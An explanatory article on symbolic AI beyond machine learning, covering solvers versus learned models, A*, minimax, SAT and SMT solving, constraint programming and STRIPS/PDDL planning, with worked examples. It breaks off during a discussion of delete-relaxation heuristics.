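# Artificial Intelligence Beyond Machine Learning: Planning, Knowledge Engineering, Intelligent Agents and Multi-Agent Systems

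## What artificial intelligence and machine learning mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research and engineering devoted to building machines, mostly computer programs, that can do things that take intelligence in people, such as using language, solving problems, drawing conclusions and deciding what to do next. Machine learning is a family of methods that set a program's behaviour by fitting it to examples or experience. Many people now associate "AI" with chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers, which are built with machine learning. Much of the field works differently. In search, planning and automated reasoning, a person writes a description of a problem, and a general algorithm works out the answer from that description without training data.

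The name "artificial intelligence" comes from the plan for a summer workshop. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten men spend two months of 1956 at Dartmouth College testing the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They listed seven topics: "neuron nets" (the ancestors of today's neural networks), self-improvement, language, abstraction, creativity, the programming of computers, and a theory of how much work a calculation needs. They thought the main obstacle was that people could not yet write programs that took full advantage of existing computers.

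In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines" and intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He conceded that nobody could yet define intelligence without referring to human beings. He listed twelve branches of the field, including search, planning, inference and learning from experience, and warned that the list was surely incomplete.

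Textbooks usually express the same idea in terms of an agent, a system that perceives an environment and chooses its own actions there in pursuit of goals. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, now in its fourth edition, builds the whole subject on agents. Its opening section, *What Is AI?*, describes the field as "the study and construction of agents that do the right thing", where the right thing depends on the objective that people supply. The similar opening section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that only an agent's actions count in judging it, so two agents with the same effect on the world are equally good, whatever goes on inside them.

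That makes for a very wide definition. A thermostat perceives and acts, and Koenig, Chan and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation*, duly count it as a rational agent, before adding that AI concentrates on more complex ones. How complex is a matter of judgement. (Lawmakers, who need a firmer boundary, have written definitions of their own.)

The best-known formal definition of machine learning is Tom Mitchell's, which an Imperial College London course page, *Definitions of Machine Learning*, reproduces. Under this definition, a program learns if its performance on a class of tasks T, according to a performance measure P, improves with experience E. In supervised learning, the experience consists of inputs paired with the correct outputs, and the program must predict the output for a new input. In self-supervised learning, the correct outputs come from the raw data, as when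 a language model trains by predicting the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run.

People define AI by an aim and machine learning by a method. Mitchell's definition of machine learning doesn't mention intelligence, and Poole and Mackworth's definition of AI doesn't specify how an agent acquires its behaviour. Russell and Norvig class machine learning as a subfield of AI and point out that some AI systems use it to achieve competence "but some do not". Machine learning is also used outside AI. Poole and Mackworth's history section, *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, lists logistic regression among the machine learning tools used across the sciences and dates it to 1832.

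### Where a program's behaviour comes from

A more useful distinction is between "learners" and "solvers", which Geffner (2018) compared in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*. Both compute a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $f(x)$. A learner derives the function from data. It starts with a fixed structure, typically a neural network, that has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training changes $\theta$ in small steps to reduce some measure of error. The trained learner then answers by evaluating $f_\theta(x)$. A solver has no training stage. Its input is a description of a problem that already determines what a correct answer is, and the solver computes that answer when asked.

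*Symbolic AI* is the usual name for methods that work on explicit, readable representations by search and inference. Researchers in symbolic AI and machine learning use the word "model" for different things. A *domain model* is an explicit description of a problem's objects, facts, actions or rules. A *learned model*, such as a language model, is a program whose parameters have been fitted to data. A *solver* is a general algorithm that derives answers from any domain model written in its input language.

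Take a delivery truck that must leave a depot, visit a set of stops and come home by the shortest route. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, give the standard domain model for a fleet of trucks with limited capacity. For one truck with room for everything, it shrinks to a few lines. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of driving from place $i$ to place $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the truck drives that leg and 0 if it doesn't. Then minimise

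$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

on condition that the truck enters every place exactly once and leaves it exactly once, and that from every group of stops at least one leg leads out of the group.

Without the last condition, a solver can return a route that no truck can drive. Suppose the depot D is 4 km from stop A, 9 from B and 8 from C, that A is 6 from B and 7 from C, and that B and C are 2 apart. The shortest round trip is D–A–B–C–D, at 20 km. If the condition is left out, the solver returns two separate loops, from D to A and back and from B to C and back, for a total of 12 km. Every place has one leg in and one leg out, but the loops are not connected. The solver has worked correctly, and the mistake was made by the person who wrote the domain model. Because the solver follows the model literally, people can also change the problem without changing the algorithm. If a street closes,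 the dispatcher deletes a leg, and if a customer wants delivery before noon, someone adds a constraint.

Established routing programs of this kind include LKH-3, HGS and OR-Tools. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) compares newer methods against them. Not all of them handle every routing problem. The paper leaves LKH-3 out of the comparison on one variant that combines several constraints, because LKH-3 doesn't support it.

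The learned approach replaces hand-written rules for choosing the next stop. An early neural network of this sort, from *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (2018), builds a route one stop at a time, giving each unvisited stop a probability. It trains by reinforcement learning, and the reward is typically the negative of the route's length. Other networks train by supervised learning on routes produced by a conventional solver. People still write some parts by hand, such as the reward and the rule against visiting a stop twice, but training determines how the network chooses among the remaining stops.

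Such a network can learn odd habits. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) examined three networks trained on maps of 100 evenly scattered points and ran them on maps of 500. Two had learned a fixed habit of sweeping around the map from the starting point, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise, while swinging back and forth between the edge and the middle. This works tolerably on scattered points but causes needless jumps between clusters on clustered ones. When the researchers retrained the clockwise network on clustered maps, it did its swinging inside one cluster before moving to the next, and its routes improved on all seven kinds of map in the test. They changed the network's behaviour by changing its training data, whereas one changes a solver's behaviour by editing the description it is given.

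Solvers and learned models are more safely distinguished by where their behaviour came from than by whether they look ahead. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) draws roughly the second distinction, saying that a solver can plan but needs knowledge of its environment, while a model-free controller acts without a plan. The third network that Askari and colleagues studied doesn't fit that distinction. They could read several of its upcoming stops from its internal activity, and when they strengthened the traces of an alternative future route, its immediate choice shifted towards that route. This is decent evidence that training can produce something like look-ahead.

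Learned routing is appealing because it is fast and needs less manual design, but it is weak on unfamiliar problems. When Ba and colleagues tested networks on problems unlike their training data, many did worse than crude rules such as "drive to the nearest stop you haven't visited".

### Soundness, completeness and difficulty

A solver is *sound* if it never returns an answer that is wrong according to its domain model. Soundness doesn't guarantee that the model itself is accurate, as the 12 km route shows. A solver is *complete* if it finds an answer whenever one exists, given enough time and memory.

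Map colouring, an example that Koenig and colleagues use, illustrates the second property. The task is to colour countries so that no two neighbours match. A systematic search tries a colour for one country, then the next, and backs up when there is a clash. Hill climbing starts from a random colouring and repeatedly makes the single change that removes the most clashes. It is often much faster, but it can get stuck where no single change helps. Restarting from a new random colouring gets it unstuck, but it still cannot determine that a map has no solution. With three colours and four countries that all border one another, it will restart forever. Systematic search has at most 81 colourings to rule out before it stops and reports that none works.

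Both properties depend on the question being asked. A routing network that can only choose unvisited stops always returns a valid round trip, so it is sound when asked for any route but not when asked for the shortest one. The same is true of a conventional solver that gives up certainty to run faster.

Many do make that trade, because trying every possibility would take too long. Twenty stops can be ordered in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways, and a computer checking a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to try them all. McCarthy and colleagues had already pointed out at Dartmouth that if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid, it can in principle try all answers in turn. They added that this is inefficient, and that the field would need a theory of how inefficient.

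Such a theory now exists. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like some fixed power of the problem's size rather than doubling with every extra item. "Is there a route under 100 km?" is in NP, because anyone holding such a route can add up the legs. The hardest problems in the class are called *NP-complete*, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Problems at least that hard, including finding the shortest route, are *NP-hard*. Ba and colleagues write that no method can solve them exactly in polynomial time, which follows only if NP-complete problems have no fast method. McCarthy wrote more carefully that they "seem to take time exponential in the size of the problem".

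PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, since a program can test candidates one at a time, reusing the same memory, and it seems to contain harder problems too. Geffner notes that deciding whether any sequence of actions leads from a given situation to a goal is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class. Part of the reason is that a problem with a short description can require an enormous plan. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg, takes over a billion moves with 30 discs, so the plan is too long to serve as short evidence that the goal can be reached. Fixing the number of steps in advance makes the problem NP-complete.

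These statements concern worst cases, and real problems often have structure that a solver can exploit. Forbus's OECD chapter, *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, describes logistics solvers that handle millions of constraints and produce better solutions than human planners. The worst-case limits also apply to learned systems. Unless NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently, a neural network that answers quickly will miss the shortest route on some maps.

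### Two hard cases

Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the late 1950s is an early example of a hand-written program with tuned constants. Samuel wrote the rules of the game and a search through possible moves. But the program also learned by Mitchell's definition, because it scored positions with a weighted sum of features and adjusted the weights based on play. It beat the Connecticut state champion in 1961. A modern counterpart in routing is automatic configuration, where software tunes the settings of a hand-written algorithm within ranges that people chose.

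One way to distinguish a tuned program from a learned model is to consider what each does without its fitted numbers. With arbitrary weights, Samuel's program still plays legal checkers, but badly. A routing solver on its default settings still returns valid routes, though they may be longer or take more time to find. A neural network without its fitted parameters produces noise. The tuned program is therefore a solver with a learned part, which can be anything from one constant to a scoring function that determines most of the play. No particular number of constants turns such a program into a learned model.

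A language model can write a domain model and run a solver on it. For example, a dispatcher types that the truck must reach the bakery by seven and can't use the old bridge. The language model turns this into variables and constraints, calls OR-Tools and returns the route. Fitted parameters produced the variables and constraints, and a general algorithm produced the route. If the solver is sound, the route satisfies every constraint as written, but if the language model left out the bridge restriction, the route may well cross the bridge. If the language model also wrote the solver, the solver's soundness is unknown until someone proves it. A person can read the constraints and check that they rule out the bridge before the truck leaves, which is far easier than checking the parameters that produced them.

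In both cases the distinction works for the parts of a system and fails as a way of putting whole products into two bins.

### The subfields

Russell and Norvig's table of contents is a fair guide to the scope of artificial intelligence. Five of the 29 chapters make up the part on machine learning, although the chapters on language and robotics also cover learning. These counts reflect how Russell and Norvig divide the subject and don't measure each area's share of current research. The table below uses similar divisions, with a separate row for knowledge engineering.

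| Subfield | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Search and constraint solving | Possible situations and moves, or variables and constraints | A path to a goal, or values that break no constraint |
| Planning | A starting situation, a goal, and actions with their effects | A course of action |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | Facts and rules in a formal language | Conclusions |
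| Knowledge engineering | What experts and documents can supply | Facts and rules that a program can use |
| Reasoning under uncertainty | Probabilities, and how good or bad each outcome is | Revised probabilities, or a decision |
| Machine learning | Examples or experience | A learned model |
| Language, vision and robotics | Text, images and sensor readings | Text, interpretations and movement |
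| Multi-agent systems | Several agents with their own goals | Coordination, agreements or competition |

A single job can draw on most of these rows. Koenig and colleagues sketch an example from chemistry. A program stores what chemists know about substances and reasons about what happens when someone mixes two of them. If nobody knows whether a substance oxidises, machine learning predicts this from experiments on other substances. Planning then finds a cheap sequence of steps for making a new substance, and if the work takes several people, it also determines who does what, where and when.

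## Search and constraint solving

Search algorithms look for a way from a starting situation to a goal. A *state* describes everything the domain model records about a situation at one moment. A *state space* is the set of possible states together with the actions that lead from one to another. Koenig and colleagues illustrate this with the eight puzzle, a square frame that holds eight numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides neighbouring tiles into the gap until all the tiles are in order. From any starting position the player can reach 9!/2 = 181,440 states, few enough for a computer to examine them all. Many planning problems have more than $10^{100}$ states, too many for any program to list, so search algorithms generate states as they go by applying actions to states they have already reached. A good search algorithm reaches the goal after generating only a tiny fraction of the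 possible states.

### Finding a cheapest path

Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published the textbook algorithm for this, A* (pronounced "A star"), in 1968. For every state $n$ that it reaches, A* computes

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is a *heuristic*, an estimate of the remaining cost from $n$ to the goal. A* keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the state with the lowest $f$ off the list and adds the states that one more action leads to. It stops when the state it takes off is a goal.

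Suppose the bottom row of the puzzle reads gap, 7, 8 and should read 7, 8, gap, with the other six tiles already in place. Let $h$ be the number of tiles out of place. The player can slide the 7 left, which gives $g = 1$, $h = 1$ and $f = 2$, or slide the 4 down from the row above, which gives $g = 1$, $h = 3$ and $f = 4$. A* explores the first option, reaches the goal by sliding the 8 left, again with $f = 2$, and stops without exploring any moves that could follow sliding the 4.

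A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining cost. The count of misplaced tiles is admissible because each of those tiles must move at least once and each move shifts only one tile. Straight-line distance is admissible on a road map because no road is shorter than the straight line.

With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns a cheapest path. To see why, let $C^*$ be the cost of the cheapest path, and suppose A* is about to stop at a goal that it has reached at some higher cost $C$. Nothing remains to be done at a goal, so $h = 0$ there and $f = C$. The list must still contain some state $n$ that lies on the cheapest path and that A* has reached at the lowest possible cost, because otherwise A* would already have followed that path to its end. Since $h(n)$ doesn't overestimate, $g(n) + h(n)$ is at most $C^*$, which is less than $C$. But A* takes the lowest $f$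 first, so it would have taken $n$ before the costlier goal. (The argument assumes that A* updates a state, and explores it again if necessary, whenever it finds a cheaper path there.)

Setting $h$ to zero everywhere is also admissible, but A* then explores states only in order of their cost from the start. The closer $h$ comes to the true remaining cost, the fewer states A* explores. One way to get a good heuristic is to solve an easier version of the problem. If tiles could slide over one another, each would need only as many moves as its distance from its proper place, so the sum of those distances is admissible and at least as high as the count of misplaced tiles. Planning programs derive heuristics automatically in a similar way. When speed matters more than finding the cheapest path, multiplying an admissible $h$ by 1.5 often makes the search much faster, and the resulting path costs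 at most 1.5 times the cheapest.

### Searching against an opponent

In a game such as chess, the opponent chooses half of the moves. *Minimax* deals with this by assuming that the opponent plays as well as possible. If $V(s)$ is the value of a position $s$ to the program, and $s'$ stands for any position one move later, then

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \text{the final score} & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max V(s') & \text{if it is the program's turn} \\ \min V(s') & \text{if it is the opponent's turn} \end{cases}$$

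Chess has too many positions for a program to follow every line to the end of the game. Programs therefore stop at some depth and apply an *evaluation function*, which uses features such as material and king safety to estimate how good a position is.

*Alpha-beta pruning* gets the same answer as minimax with less work. Suppose the program has two moves, A and B, and has found that the opponent's best reply to A leaves a position worth 3. The first reply to B that it looks at leaves a position worth 2. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2, and the program can drop B without looking at any other replies. Alpha is the best score that the program can already guarantee, here 3, and beta is the corresponding bound for the opponent. The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. With 35 legal moves in each position, a search six moves deep has about 1.8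 billion final positions. If the program always tries the best move first, it evaluates only about 86,000 of them.

IBM's Deep Blue used this kind of search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It had 480 purpose-built chess chips and examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, searching forcing lines more deeply than others. Its evaluation function combined about 8,000 features, and the IBM team set most of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters. Data played a small part, since Deep Blue could draw on statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games in the opening. Deep Blue relied less on learning than Samuel's checkers program had nearly four decades earlier, and far less than today's strongest game programs, which combine search with learned evaluation.

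### Boolean satisfiability

Many problems, such as timetabling, require a set of choices that don't clash rather than a sequence of moves. The simplest general form of such problems is *Boolean satisfiability*, or SAT. The input is a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and a SAT solver determines whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. SAT was the first problem proved to be NP-complete. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) lists software verification, circuit comparison and software package installation among the tasks that people translate into SAT.

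Suppose a college must fit three exams into two slots, morning and afternoon, and every pair of exams has students in common. Let $x_1$ be true if exam 1 is in the morning and false if it is in the afternoon, and likewise for $x_2$ and $x_3$. Solvers usually take their input as a list of *clauses*, each of which offers alternatives, at least one of which must hold. No two exams can both be in the morning, which gives three clauses, and no two can both be in the afternoon, which gives three more ($\lnot$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or"):

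$$(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2) \quad (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_3) \quad (\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \quad (x_1 \lor x_3) \quad (x_2 \lor x_3)$$

The solver starts with a guess, say that $x_1$ is true. The first clause now has only one alternative left, so $x_2$ must be false. The second clause makes $x_3$ false in the same way. This step is called *unit propagation*, and it applies whenever all but one of a clause's alternatives have failed, so the remaining one must hold. But now both alternatives of the last clause, $x_2 \lor x_3$, have failed. This is a conflict, so the solver *backtracks*, undoing the guess and trying the other value. If $x_1$ is false, the fourth and fifth clauses make $x_2$ and $x_3$ true, which breaks the third clause. Both values of $x_1$ have failed, so no timetable exists.

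The standard method from the early 1960s until the 1990s was to guess, propagate and backtrack. Most modern solvers add *conflict-driven clause learning*, which works out the reason for each conflict and records it as a new clause. In the first conflict above, $x_2 \lor x_3$ failed because $x_1$ had ruled out both $x_2$ and $x_3$. The solver combines $(x_2 \lor x_3)$ with $(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)$ to get $(\lnot x_1 \lor x_3)$. It then combines that with $(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_3)$ to get $\lnot x_1$, which means that exam 1 cannot be in the morning, regardless of when the other exams are held.

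Clause learning saves no work with three exams, but suppose the college has 40 other exams that clash with nothing, and the solver assigns those first. Plain backtracking reaches the conflict over exams 1 to 3, goes back to the fortieth exam, moves it to the other slot, and meets the same conflict. It repeats this for all $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) arrangements of the irrelevant exams. With clause learning, the solver derives $\lnot x_1$ at the first conflict and, since that clause doesn't involve the other 40 exams, jumps back past all of them. It then meets the second conflict without having guessed anything, and stops.

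Clause learning is deduction. The solver derived $\lnot x_1$ from three clauses it already had, so $\lnot x_1$ holds in every solution, and adding it cannot rule out a valid timetable. Unlike a machine-learned model, which generalises from examples and may be wrong about the next case, a learned clause always follows from the formula it came from, though it may well be false for another college's exams.

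The solver arguably fits Mitchell's definition of machine learning, since it gets better at the problem as it meets more conflicts. Many solvers also keep a score for each variable, raise it when the variable takes part in a conflict, and use these scores to guess values for high-scoring variables first. But the scores affect only the order of the search, so a bad guess slows the solver without changing which answers are correct.

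### Checking a "no"

When a SAT solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, anyone can check the answer by putting the solver's values for the variables into the formula. A report that the formula is unsatisfiable is harder to trust, because a bug that made the solver skip half of the search could produce the same output. Solvers therefore write an *unsatisfiability certificate*, a proof that a separate program can check.

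For the exams, a certificate needs only two lines, the learned clause $\lnot x_1$ and a contradiction. To check the first line, the checker assumes that $x_1$ is true and runs unit propagation until it reaches a conflict. It then adds $\lnot x_1$ to the clauses and propagates again, and a second conflict confirms the contradiction. The checker never has to guess a variable's value, so it can be much simpler than the solver, and researchers have proved several such checkers correct.

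A user who checks every certificate can use a solver without a proof that it is sound. Green and colleagues had coding agents, running on the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, write specialised SAT solvers from scratch for 189 families of formulas. They then also ran the best solver for each family on all the other families. The checking tools rejected answers in seven of these pairings. Six were false alarms caused by a bug in a tool that prepares proofs for the verified checker. The seventh was a real error by a solver that read its input in blocks of 64 kilobytes and could lose a minus sign at the edge of a block, turning "not $x$" into "$x$".

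*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking proofs takes roughly as long as solving. On one family of problems in Green and colleagues' experiment, a specialised solver scored 917 times better than the best general one, but more than three times worse once checking time was counted, because its proofs were quick to write and slow to check.

### How good the solvers are

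The SAT Competition has compared solvers on difficult formulas since 2002. In 2025, the winner of the main track, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, as Codel and colleagues report. An answer that a formula has no solution counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. In 2026 the winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 under the same time limit, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a competing research group. The organisers choose a new set of formulas each year, so the lower number doesn't mean that solvers got worse.

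Extra hardware can help surprisingly little. SAtRes' own solver solved 300 formulas on 32 processor cores with up to 1,000 seconds for each, and 301 on 800 cores with up to 200 seconds for each. The second run could use five times as much processor time per formula, though it also finished sooner. These parallel results are less certain than those of the main track, because the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* requires certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers in the main track but only for "yes" answers in the parallel track. SAtRes also entered a version that checked its proofs while running, and that version did considerably worse.

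Better algorithms have mattered more than faster computers. Armin Biere, who develops leading SAT solvers, reran past competition winners on the same computers, using the formulas from the 2022 competition. A 2016 winner solved 237, a 2021 winner 284 and the 2023 winner 272, so progress was not steady.

Language models now help write solvers, though the finished programs still work by search and deduction. Green and colleagues note that the makers of AE-Kissat-MAB used language models to improve existing solver code. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used language model agents to rewrite whole solvers. In their own test, the best of these solved 347 of the 2025 competition formulas, against 334 for AE-Kissat-MAB. For 2026, the competition created separate prizes for solvers that AI had written or tuned.

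The specialised solvers in Green and colleagues' study cost an average of $37 each and, with checking included, scored about five times better than the best general solver for each family. Many of them recovered structure lost in translating the original problem into clauses, and none contained new algorithms. For example, one family of formulas describes placing too many rooks on a chessboard without any two attacking each other. The specialised solver identifies the board from thousands of true-or-false clauses and counts its rows, while a general solver works only with the clauses.

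### Solvers that keep the structure

Another way to preserve structure is to leave it untranslated. As Rushby explains in *SMT Solvers*, *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) extends SAT with arithmetic and other subjects that have their own reasoning procedures. Suppose a formula contains the statements "A starts before B", "B starts before C" and "C starts before A". A typical SMT solver first treats each statement as a plain Boolean variable, and its SAT component may set all three to true. A separate procedure for arithmetic then finds that they can't all be true and returns a new clause, "at least one of these is false". The SAT component adds this clause and continues searching.

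Amazon Web Services uses SMT to check who can access its customers' data. Customers write access policies containing statements that allow or deny requests. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into formulas. In their example, one policy lets students read an exam paper and teaching assistants read both the paper and the answers. A second lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers.

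To compare the two policies, Zelkova uses a solver to search for a request that the first allows and the second refuses. None exists, so the second policy is at least as permissive as the first. The second also allows many requests that the first refuses. Under it, somebody who is neither a student nor a teaching assistant can read the class roster and even the exam answers, because the policy denies the answers only to students. The solver covers all possible requests at once, whereas nobody could try them one by one, and a simple search for suspicious patterns might miss this problem.

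The general problem that Zelkova solves is PSPACE-complete, but real policies are much easier than the worst case. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds. Whalen reports in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* that by 2023 Amazon was using SAT and SMT solvers more than a billion times a day, for security checks like these and for much harder questions about code and hardware.

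Hardware verification works in much the same way. To check that an optimised circuit still does what the original did, an engineer uses a solver to search for an input on which the two circuits' outputs differ. If there is none, the circuits are equivalent, which testing could establish only by trying every input. Many such problems involve binary numbers of fixed length, the form in which chips handle numbers. The best solver in SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025) solved 10,523 of 10,703 formulas about such numbers within 20 minutes each, with no wrong answers.

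*Constraint programming* keeps a different kind of structure, with variables that can take many values, such as the hours of a day or the rooms in a building, and constraints that can cover many variables at once. The exam problem becomes three variables, each with two possible values, and a single constraint, "all different". A solver with a counting procedure for that constraint can show without guessing that two slots are too few for three exams. On larger problems the solver removes values that can't be part of any solution, guesses when it can remove no more, and backtracks when a variable has no values left.

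MiniZinc, a language for describing such problems, has an annual competition, whose 20 problems for 2026 included warehouse layouts, workforce allocation and picture puzzles. In the results from MiniZinc (2026), OR-Tools CP-SAT, which belongs to the same toolkit as the routing software the dispatcher might use, won four of the five categories. QiuQi-MIXSolver won the fifth, for local search. The organisers also ran several well-known solvers that were ineligible for prizes, including the commercial programs Gurobi and CPLEX, so winning a category does not by itself mean that CP-SAT beat them.

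## Classical planning

Planning means working out a course of action that leads from a given situation to a goal. In *classical planning*, the simplest version, the initial state is fully known, each action has a single, certain outcome, and only actions change the state. Solving such a problem means searching a state space, as in the eight puzzle. Programmers usually write an eight-puzzle solver for that puzzle alone and supply the heuristic themselves, but a planner accepts any domain model written in its input language and has to derive a heuristic from it.

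### Facts and actions

Suppose one road joins town A to town B and another joins B to C. A truck is at A, a package is at B, and the package has to get to C. Seven facts, each true or false, describe every situation in this problem: the truck is at A, at B or at C, and the package is at A, at B, at C or in the truck. A state is the set of facts that are true.

An action $a$ consists of three sets of facts. Its preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$ must be true beforehand, its add effects $\text{add}(a)$ become true, and its delete effects $\text{del}(a)$ become false. The action is applicable in a state $s$ if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the state

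$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

A planning task consists of the facts, the actions, an initial state $I$ and a goal $G$, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that turns $I$ into a state containing all of $G$. The shortest plan for the package has four steps:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
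|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | truck at A | truck at B | truck at A |
| Load at B | truck at B, package at B | package in truck | package at B |
| Drive from B to C | truck at B | truck at C | truck at B |
| Unload at C | truck at C, package in truck | package at C | package in truck |

Including the return drives and the loading and unloading in the other towns, there are ten actions. The truck can be in three places and the package in four, so there are 12 states.

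The three sets come from STRIPS, a program that Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described as part of robot research at the Stanford Research Institute. One example is an action for pushing an object from one place to another. It requires the robot and the object to be at the starting place, deletes those two facts, and adds the corresponding facts about the destination. An earlier system had relied on theorem proving for all of its planning and ran into the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. STRIPS instead kept every fact that an action didn't delete. It used a theorem prover only within a single state, to check which actions were applicable and whether the goal held. To choose actions, it looked for one whose effects would achieve an unmet part of the goal, then tried to achieve that action's preconditions.

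The 1971 program allowed states to contain general rules, such as "an object in one place is not in a different place". Researchers now use the name STRIPS for the simpler language of facts and sets defined above.

In 1998, Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, as a common input language for the first International Planning Competition. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain its division into two files. The domain file defines the types of objects, their possible relations and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Driving looks like this in PDDL, where question marks introduce parameters:

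```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?x ?y - town)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?x) (road ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?y) (not (at ?t ?x))))
```

Many planners start by *grounding* such a description, which means filling in the parameters in every useful way. Two roads, each open in both directions, give four drive actions. Adding a road to a fourth town requires changing only the task file.

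Finding a plan is hard, but checking it against its domain model is easy. To check it, a program simulates the actions in order, confirms that each is applicable when it is reached, and tests whether the goal holds at the end.

### How hard it is

With ten towns, ten packages and one truck, the truck has ten possible positions and each package has eleven. That makes $10 \times 11^{10}$, or about $2.6 \times 10^{11}$, states, although 120 facts can describe them all. A program that examined a million states a second would take three days to go through them, and with twenty packages it would take about 200 million years.

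Geffner's observation that planning is PSPACE-complete rests on a proof in Bylander's *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994). The first half of the proof shows that a modest amount of memory is enough, by describing a procedure that determines whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from one state to another. The procedure tries every possible middle state and checks whether it can be reached from the start in $N/2$ steps and whether the end can be reached from it in another $N/2$. It makes each of these checks in the same way, halving the number of steps again. With $n$ facts there are at most $2^n$ states, and a plan never needs to visit a state twice, so about $n$ halvings reduce the problem to single steps. The procedure may take an extremely long time, but it only has to remember a few states for each halving.

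Bylander shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by turning an arbitrary computation into a planning task. Facts record the contents of each memory cell, and actions carry out the steps. The goal is reachable exactly if the computation accepts its input. Actions with two preconditions and two effects, such as loading a package, are enough for this.

Bylander thought his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", meaning planning by a general program that accepts any domain. They rule out a planner that is fast on all tasks, unless PSPACE problems turn out to be easy, but we can infer little from them about any particular domain. For example, if roads connect all the towns, a truck can deliver packages one at a time, and a program can write down such a plan almost instantly, regardless of the number of states. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard,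 because choosing the order of stops is much like the routing problem. Bylander suggested looking at average running times, and cited work showing that most planning tasks are easy under certain assumptions about how they are distributed.

He also identified the easy cases. If no action deletes anything and no precondition or goal requires a fact to be false, a program can quickly determine whether a plan exists. Few real tasks meet these conditions, but a planner can treat a task as if it did and use the result as a heuristic.

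### Ignoring what actions delete

The *delete relaxation* of a planning task is the same task with the delete effects removed. After the truck drives from A to B, it is at both A and B. After loading, the package is in the truck and still at B. Facts only accumulate, so the planner can keep applying actions until no new facts appear, then check whether they include the goal.

The cost of an optimal plan for the relaxed task is called $h^+$. Every plan for the original task also works when nothing is deleted, so $h^+$ never exceeds the true cost and is therefore an admissible heuristic. For the package at B, $h^+$ is 4, the same as the true cost.

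Unfortunately, as Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, point out, computing $h^+$ is itself NP-hard. One action can help with several goals at once, and finding the cheapest combination takes a search of its own. A planner needs a heuristic value for every state it reaches, perhaps millions of them, so it has to settle for an approximation. Bonet and Geffner define two. Both estimate the cost $h(p)$ of reaching each single fact $p$ from a state $s$. When every action costs 1,

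$$h(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \in s \\ \min\limits_{a \text{ adds } p} \big[\,1 + h(\text{pre}(a))\,\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The approximations differ in how they combine the costs of several facts, whether these are the preconditions of an action or the parts of the goal. The max heuristic, $h_{\max}$, takes the highest cost, and the additive heuristic, $h_{\text{add}}$, takes the sum.

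| Fact | $h_{\max}$ | $h_{\text{add}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| truck at A | 0 | 0 |
| package at B | 0 | 0 |
| truck at B | 1 | 1 |
| truck at C | 2 | 2 |
| package in truck | 1 + max(1, 0) = 2 | 1 + (1 + 0) = 2 |
| package at C | 1 + max(2, 2) = 3 | 1 + (2 + 2) = 5 |

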